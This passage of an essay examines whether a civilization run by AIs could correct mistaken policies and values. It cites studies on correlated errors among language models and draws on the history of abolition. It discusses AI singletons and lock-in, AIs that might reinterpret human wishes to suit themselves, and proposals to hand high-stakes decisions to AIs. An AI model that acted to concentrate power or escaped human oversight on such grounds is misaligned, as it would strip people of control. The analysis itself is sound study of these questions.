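| 0 | 9 votes | 1,000 votes |
| 0.1 | 5 votes | 9.9 votes |
| 0.39 (the nine models) | 2.2 votes | 2.6 votes |
| 1 | 1 vote | 1 vote |

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9 per cent of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better. By a rough estimate, human panels were about twice as independent as the model panel. That comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of a hundred human judges, so a model that disagreed with most of those judges was counted as wrong.

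Other studies found a similar lack of independence but differed on whether voting helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent. The majority was therefore wrong on about 14 per cent of questions that at least one model answered correctly, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

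Besides voting, a plural society of AIs could let groups act on minority opinions and compare the results, as two Chinese provinces did with household farming. The groups would need real freedom to differ. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty employers each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if each employer had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but when judges are similar, a person misjudged by one is also less likely to be judged correctly by another.

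Forecasts show the same tendency, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies about 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Much of that correlation may come from the uncertainty of the events. If two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 50 per cent chance, their errors will be identical whatever happens.

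Models also resemble one another in their values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that the value profiles of ten leading models nearly all correlated above 0.85, while people varied much more. The main exception was Google's Gemini, which averaged 0.70. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), ten values made up 81.6 per cent of the values that models mentioned when explaining moral judgements, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2 per cent of theirs. So several AI powers might agree on a wrong aim even if none had forced it on the others.

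Future AIs need not be this similar. Tieman and Markou measured how much two models' writing had in common by compressing their answers together, since shared patterns make the combined file smaller. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on errors as the pairs that differed least. Differences in what the answers meant were almost unrelated to this excess agreement. A society could use such a test to choose AIs that would check one another better. A singleton could use it too, but it could also switch off any AI whose disagreement it disliked.

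Rival powers may have trouble keeping their AIs independent even if they want to. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that governments that control their media can affect what language models produce. Waight and Yang report in *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* that the results held when they repeated the tests for publication. An AI in a free country can therefore pick up a censored country's bias through its training data.

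### No one outside

Other countries have helped states recover from failures or pushed them to change course. American grain helped feed Bihar, and defeat in war led Russia's tsar to free the serfs. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton would have no foreign supplier to help if a plan failed, and no foreign success to make its officials doubt the plan. Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth to meet alien competitors eventually, but only in about a billion years.

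A singleton might also understand its own people less well than today's autocracies do. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang explains that the AIs autocracies use for repression get useful information from democracies' data. Law thinks this data helps only partly, because political language on foreign platforms differs from the coded speech inside China. A singleton that censored everyone would have no uncensored data from outside to use.

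Outsiders can spread errors as well as correct them, as when Ethiopia copied Tanzania's planned villages. In a world with many powers, each has more examples to learn from, including bad ones.

The argument for permanent lock-in assumes a singleton, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Goldstein and Salib object that one may never exist. They note that no institution in history has had such dominance, and they see no obvious path to it from today's democracies, since elections, individual rights and the separation of powers exist largely to prevent it. But a world government has only recently become technically possible, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. MacAskill adds that if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

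The lack of precedents also weakens the argument from history. Every autocracy on record, including imperial China, had neighbours. We can study how autocracies performed in a world of many states, but we have no singleton to compare them with.

### Would unity last, and would division help?

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could hold together. A world government would need specialized parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries, and each would develop its own interests. Human factions cooperate most readily against a common enemy, and without one they would compete for independence and sometimes fight. A superintelligent dictator would either lose track of them or have to take so many of their conflicts into its mind that it could no longer act consistently.

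Copies of one AI with the same goal might not need an enemy to keep them united. Palladium replies that even agencies with the same ultimate values have conflicting practical interests. It also cites theorems by Kurt Gödel and others which suggest that no consistent system of calculation can fully predict its own behaviour. But these theorems do not rule out a lasting AI government, because a government can stay in power without being able to prove that it always will.

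Even if a singleton did split, the split might not correct its errors. As Palladium acknowledges, war destroys any values that do not help a faction survive and win. Tens of millions of people died in some of unified China's collapses. A civil war might end a singleton after centuries of harm and leave its victims no better off.

A world that stayed divided might also stop changing. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill considers what would happen if defence became permanently much easier than attack, which he thinks might be true between star systems. Each bloc could then hold its territory indefinitely, and no foreign army could remove a terrible government. Each bloc could also have rulers who never die and citizens designed to approve of them.

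Foreign examples might still get through, as they did in the Soviet Union if Caplan is right. Goldstein and Salib argue that people who shut out unwelcome ideas usually suffer for it. A visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid them, for example, may die there. But a society loses power through isolation mainly when it has to compete, and secure borders would remove much of that pressure, so their reply is weakest in a world of perfectly secure blocs. Secure borders would still keep one bloc's disaster from spreading to the others, but the people or AIs inside a badly run bloc would depend on its rulers to let ideas in and let residents leave.

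## Mistaken means and mistaken values

Accurate reports, rival powers and foreign examples could help an AI civilization drop a failing policy, provided its rulers saw the result as a failure. Almost any ruler sees famine as a failure, since starving peasants grow less grain and pay less tax. But a successor civilization might pursue a wrong aim and achieve it, and then its members would see nothing to correct.

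*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an essay about the far future, describes how people who pay attention to experience keep the policies that work and drop the ones that fail. Its example is the Chinese government advising Cuba's to adopt market reforms. Such advice makes sense between governments that both want more output. A Jamaican planter in 1780 had no similar reason to change, because his estate was producing the sugar and profit he wanted.

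The arguments for spreading power also depend on shared aims. Nine provinces can learn from one another's farm policies only if they can tell which did best. If all nine look only at the harvest, they may copy the province that works its labourers hardest and spread that mistreatment.

### How little of the evidence concerns values

| Case | Error of means | Error of value | What the state corrected |
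|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger in India | Late famine relief | Tolerating chronic hunger | Mostly the means |
| Great Leap Forward | Communes and quotas that led to famine | Putting cities before villagers | The means |
| Tanzania's villages | Bad sites, unprofitable communal fields | Moving people without their consent | Some of the means |
| Coerced birth control | A backlash in India, too few births in China | Overriding consent | The means; in India also the value, for men |
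| Slavery and serfdom | Serfdom held Russia back | Treating people as property | The value in Britain, France and the United States; mainly the means in Russia |
| China's farm reform | Unproductive collective farms | Not at issue | The means |

Only two rows of the table show a state giving up a wrong aim, and the Indian one is weak evidence of a change in values. Men who voted against forced sterilization were protecting themselves, which did not require new values, and the same electorate later tolerated pressure on poor women to be sterilized. Nearly all the evidence about correcting mistaken values therefore comes from the abolition of slavery.

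Abolition may amount to a single case, although several countries went through it. The podcast 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, notes that a persistent effort to ban slavery took hold only once in history. Several northern American states acted before Britain had a national campaign, and France freed the people enslaved in its colonies in 1794, so Brown goes too far when he says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. But the movements were connected. The British campaigner Thomas Clarkson's map of the influences on abolition included the American Quaker Anthony Benezet and the French thinkers Montesquieu and Rousseau. Comparing these countries therefore shows how different political systems responded to much the same moral argument, but not how often societies find such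 an argument.

### Testimony from the victims

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that victims supply evidence the powerful cannot get just by thinking. In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she recalls that slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than northern wage workers. Yet enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

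Anderson contrasts this evidence with the reasoning of Nicolas de Condorcet, a French philosopher who opposed slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, because denying them equality violated their rights. He accepted that slavery also violated people's rights, but proposed freeing enslaved people over decades. Anderson sees this difference as a bias that more solitary thought did not remove.

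Victims of slavery had a clearer influence after abolition. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work, and so won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them.

The philosopher Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, objects that enslaved people took little direct part in Britain's campaign against the slave trade. Most of those who signed petitions or gave up sugar were white Britons, and Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano were a small minority. Brown adds that white abolitionists did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. Even so, many of the campaign's arguments drew on conversations with former slaves, though other people largely decided how to use that testimony. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 later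 helped push Parliament towards emancipation.

An AI civilization might harm beings who could not object. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people who suffered discrimination could protest and strike, but the roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day cannot. Engineers could design digital minds that never complained about their servitude and even enjoyed it, which might still be wrong. People who never exist cannot object either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. Someone who thinks extra happy lives make the world better may consider the smaller population an enormous loss.

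If humans died out, they would still leave a vast written record, and AIs that learned from it would know a good deal about what people had wanted. But if the AIs interpreted the record in a way that suited them, no human would be left to object as freed people did to the abolitionists' idea of free labour.

Others can sometimes campaign for victims who cannot campaign for themselves, as people have done to win animal welfare laws in many countries. But factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Advocates for animals have so far achieved much less than enslaved people and their allies did.

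### Outsiders with little to lose

Quakers, who did much to start and organize the British campaign, had owned slaves themselves. Brown thinks they could change because they took pride in differing from their neighbours and had no hierarchy to silence dissenters. At first they gave up slaveholding to show what it meant to be a Quaker, and only later tried to persuade everyone else.

Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, looked for the other groups that joined. They collected about 12,000 British petitions from 1788 to 1833 and found more petitioning where industry was growing. Among prominent men, manufacturers were more likely than other social or economic groups to subscribe to the main abolitionist society, and only being a Quaker predicted membership more strongly.

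Self-interest explains part of this pattern. In the Parliament that debated abolition in 1833, 30 per cent of members with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, but only one manufacturer had ties to plantations. Values seem to have mattered too. Titled members appear to have supported abolition less than the merchants did, even though only 7 per cent of them had links to slave ownership. The evidence for this difference in support is weak. Titled members also appealed less often to fairness and avoiding harm in their speeches. The first groups to support abolition had unusual values and little income at stake.

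A singleton would have no foreign critics, but it could in principle have domestic ones, like the Quakers who lived under the British government, if it let them organize. A world of many AI powers might have more room for dissent, though today's models already have very similar values.

Outsiders can also change a society's values without improving them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the church was under intense pressure from the United States government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The government's pressure would have been just as effective if polygamy had been harmless.

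### Principles a society already professes

Many Britons already knew that slavery was wrong. Brown describes people who heard about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that killing animals for food is cruel but eat meat anyway.

Tam explains the inaction by a shared idea of national honour, that Britain's greatness rested on trade and property. In her account, abolitionists won by appealing to another part of British identity, pride in freedom from arbitrary power, which slavery plainly violated. When the judge Lord Mansfield ruled in 1772 against an owner who wanted to ship an enslaved man back to the colonies, the public took him to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law.

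The quarrel with America made the hypocrisy harder to ignore. In the 1770s American patriots blamed slavery on British slave merchants, and the British blamed it on American planters. Brown points out that neither side could have used slavery as an accusation unless both saw something wrong with it.

If Brown and Tam are right, abolition shows how people came to act on a value they already held, and is weaker evidence that a society can discover a value it lacks. But Brown and Tam may underrate how much beliefs changed. Brown himself now gives more weight to the new ideas of the eighteenth century than he did in his book on abolition. By the middle of that century, people were coming to see one old justification for slavery, that enslaved captives had escaped death in a just war, as ridiculous.

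AIs might be easier to hold to their principles, because companies write some of those principles down. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) quotes a document in which the company Anthropic asks its AI, Claude, to care about the interests of everyone with a stake in its actions. If Claude's successors ignored some group's suffering, a critic could quote that passage to them. But someone has to notice that they aren't following their principles, and others have to care. Tam concedes that appealing to shared commitments doesn't push a community to change if every member is blind to the wrong.

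### Institutions, trade and reflection

Goldstein and Salib largely avoid the problem. They hope that open debate will improve people's values, but they are not convinced that their defence of liberal institutions depends on this moral progress, since markets can raise welfare even when traders are selfish. By welfare they mean people getting what they prefer. They concede that permanently fixed values might be more worrying if welfare depends on objective goods such as friendship or art.

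That concession should probably go further. A market serves those who can buy and sell. In 1800 the sugar market served planters and consumers while treating enslaved people as goods. Goldstein and Salib therefore give good reasons to trust liberal institutions with policies for people whose interests already count, but they explain much less about how anyone else's interests would come to count.

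MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would arrive at the right values, even with superintelligent advisers. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people would prefer not to learn them, or would learn them and not act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Today's agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, because people have done so little moral reflection. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

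MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. If most people wanted a comfortable, familiar society and a minority wanted as many happy beings as possible, the majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have the others. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could likewise give others resources in return for treating them well. Trade achieves less when two groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Bargaining also invites threats, since someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who cared handed over resources. MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, has an expected value of 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, compared with less than 1 per cent in his earlier book.

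Britain's payment to slave owners resembled a moral trade, but it depended on a large movement of people who already opposed slavery. Trade can give a minority's values more influence, but someone has to hold those values first. This is a reason to spread power widely, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right view. Majority rule is not enough, though, because a majority can ban things that only a minority values.

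Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, would rely on reflection and eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The AIs would first have to show that they were honest, capable, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values. The blogger argues that keeping humans in charge with AI advisers would not be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice that they find demanding or strange, and compares this to giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Goldstein and Salib would let such AIs argue for their conclusions but not impose them, and they admit that the AIs might struggle to persuade people.

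The chess comparison leaves out the main difficulty. We know that Carlsen plays chess better than a beginner because he wins, but people have no agreed way to tell who has won an argument about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could probably recognize an AI that argued well, but they would have more trouble telling whether a conclusion they found repugnant was an important discovery or a serious mistake. The blogger also suggests acting only when AIs from several companies agree, but language models share so many errors that their agreement might be weak evidence that they are right.

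If good reflection is what matters, one wise authority could do better than a hundred careless ones, but good reflection may require many different thinkers. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online discussion started by the writer Wei Dai, Dai argues that humans are too bad at philosophy and too easy to manipulate to oversee powerful AIs safely, and that more time to think would not fix this. Another participant credits past moral progress partly to people with different blind spots correcting one another, and worries that a few similar AIs could dominate the conversation. The order in which people meet ideas also affects where they end up, so a single mind might reach a different conclusion if it had read other books first. Independent thinkers do not have to live in separate states, though. A singleton that protected many kinds of dissenters might reflect better than a dozen rival powers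 that all used the same AI.

### The problem of keeping score

A famine policy has failed if people starve, whatever anyone thinks about ethics. But calling abolition a correction, rather than just a change, requires a moral standard, and the obvious one is our own view of slavery. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that people learned something without assuming our current beliefs are right. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that values have, by definition, moved towards modern ones. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might be more authoritarian and regard that as progress.

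Anderson answers by examining how people changed their minds. In a medical trial, researchers conceal who received the real drug, because hope distorts judgement. As she told Examining Ethics, concealment does not guarantee a true result, but it makes the result more reliable. Power also distorts moral judgement, and letting victims answer back in debate removes some of the distortion.

Her test is not neutral, since someone who thought enslaved people did not matter would see no reason to consult them. But it is not entirely circular, because slaveholders themselves claimed that the people they enslaved were content, and the escapes were evidence against that claim.

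Someone who denies that there are moral truths cannot say that abolition brought people closer to one, but can say that people would endorse it on reflection, if they knew the facts and reasoned consistently. On this view, people can still be mistaken about what to want, just as a thirsty person may reach for a glass without knowing that it contains poison. Condorcet still made a mistake if he would have dropped his double standard once someone pointed it out.

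The restatement also preserves the difference between argument and manipulation. In the discussion that Dai started, one participant imagines a hypnotist who makes someone believe a false answer to an arithmetic problem. The victim feels certain but would hardly endorse being convinced that way. The participant argues more broadly that even a method we endorse can miss the truth, as a careful search can miss a number's factors. Another replies that arithmetic has an answer that does not depend on the method, whereas in ethics there may be no answer beyond the one we reach through reflection we endorse.

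The restatement no longer guarantees a single right answer. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* describes two hypothetical superintelligent beings, one that prizes perfection and another that prizes self-expression. Each might examine itself and the world and decide not to change. By the same reasoning, a slaveholder who still approved of slavery after full reflection would not be mistaken, though the rest of us could still oppose him.

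It also matters whose reflection counts. If only the members of an AI civilization count, a civilization designed to approve of itself will pass the test automatically. If humans count, they can try to specify the standard in advance, as Anthropic does in the document that Bentham's Bulldog quotes. Under that document, Claude should follow a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, it should follow the document's own ideals, as refined by reflection.

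The blogger proposes a similar compromise in case there are no moral truths. If half of humanity would support one moral theory after ideal reflection, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament would with its seats divided in those proportions. Both proposals rely on predicting what humans would think, and nobody could check the predictions by asking humans if none were left.
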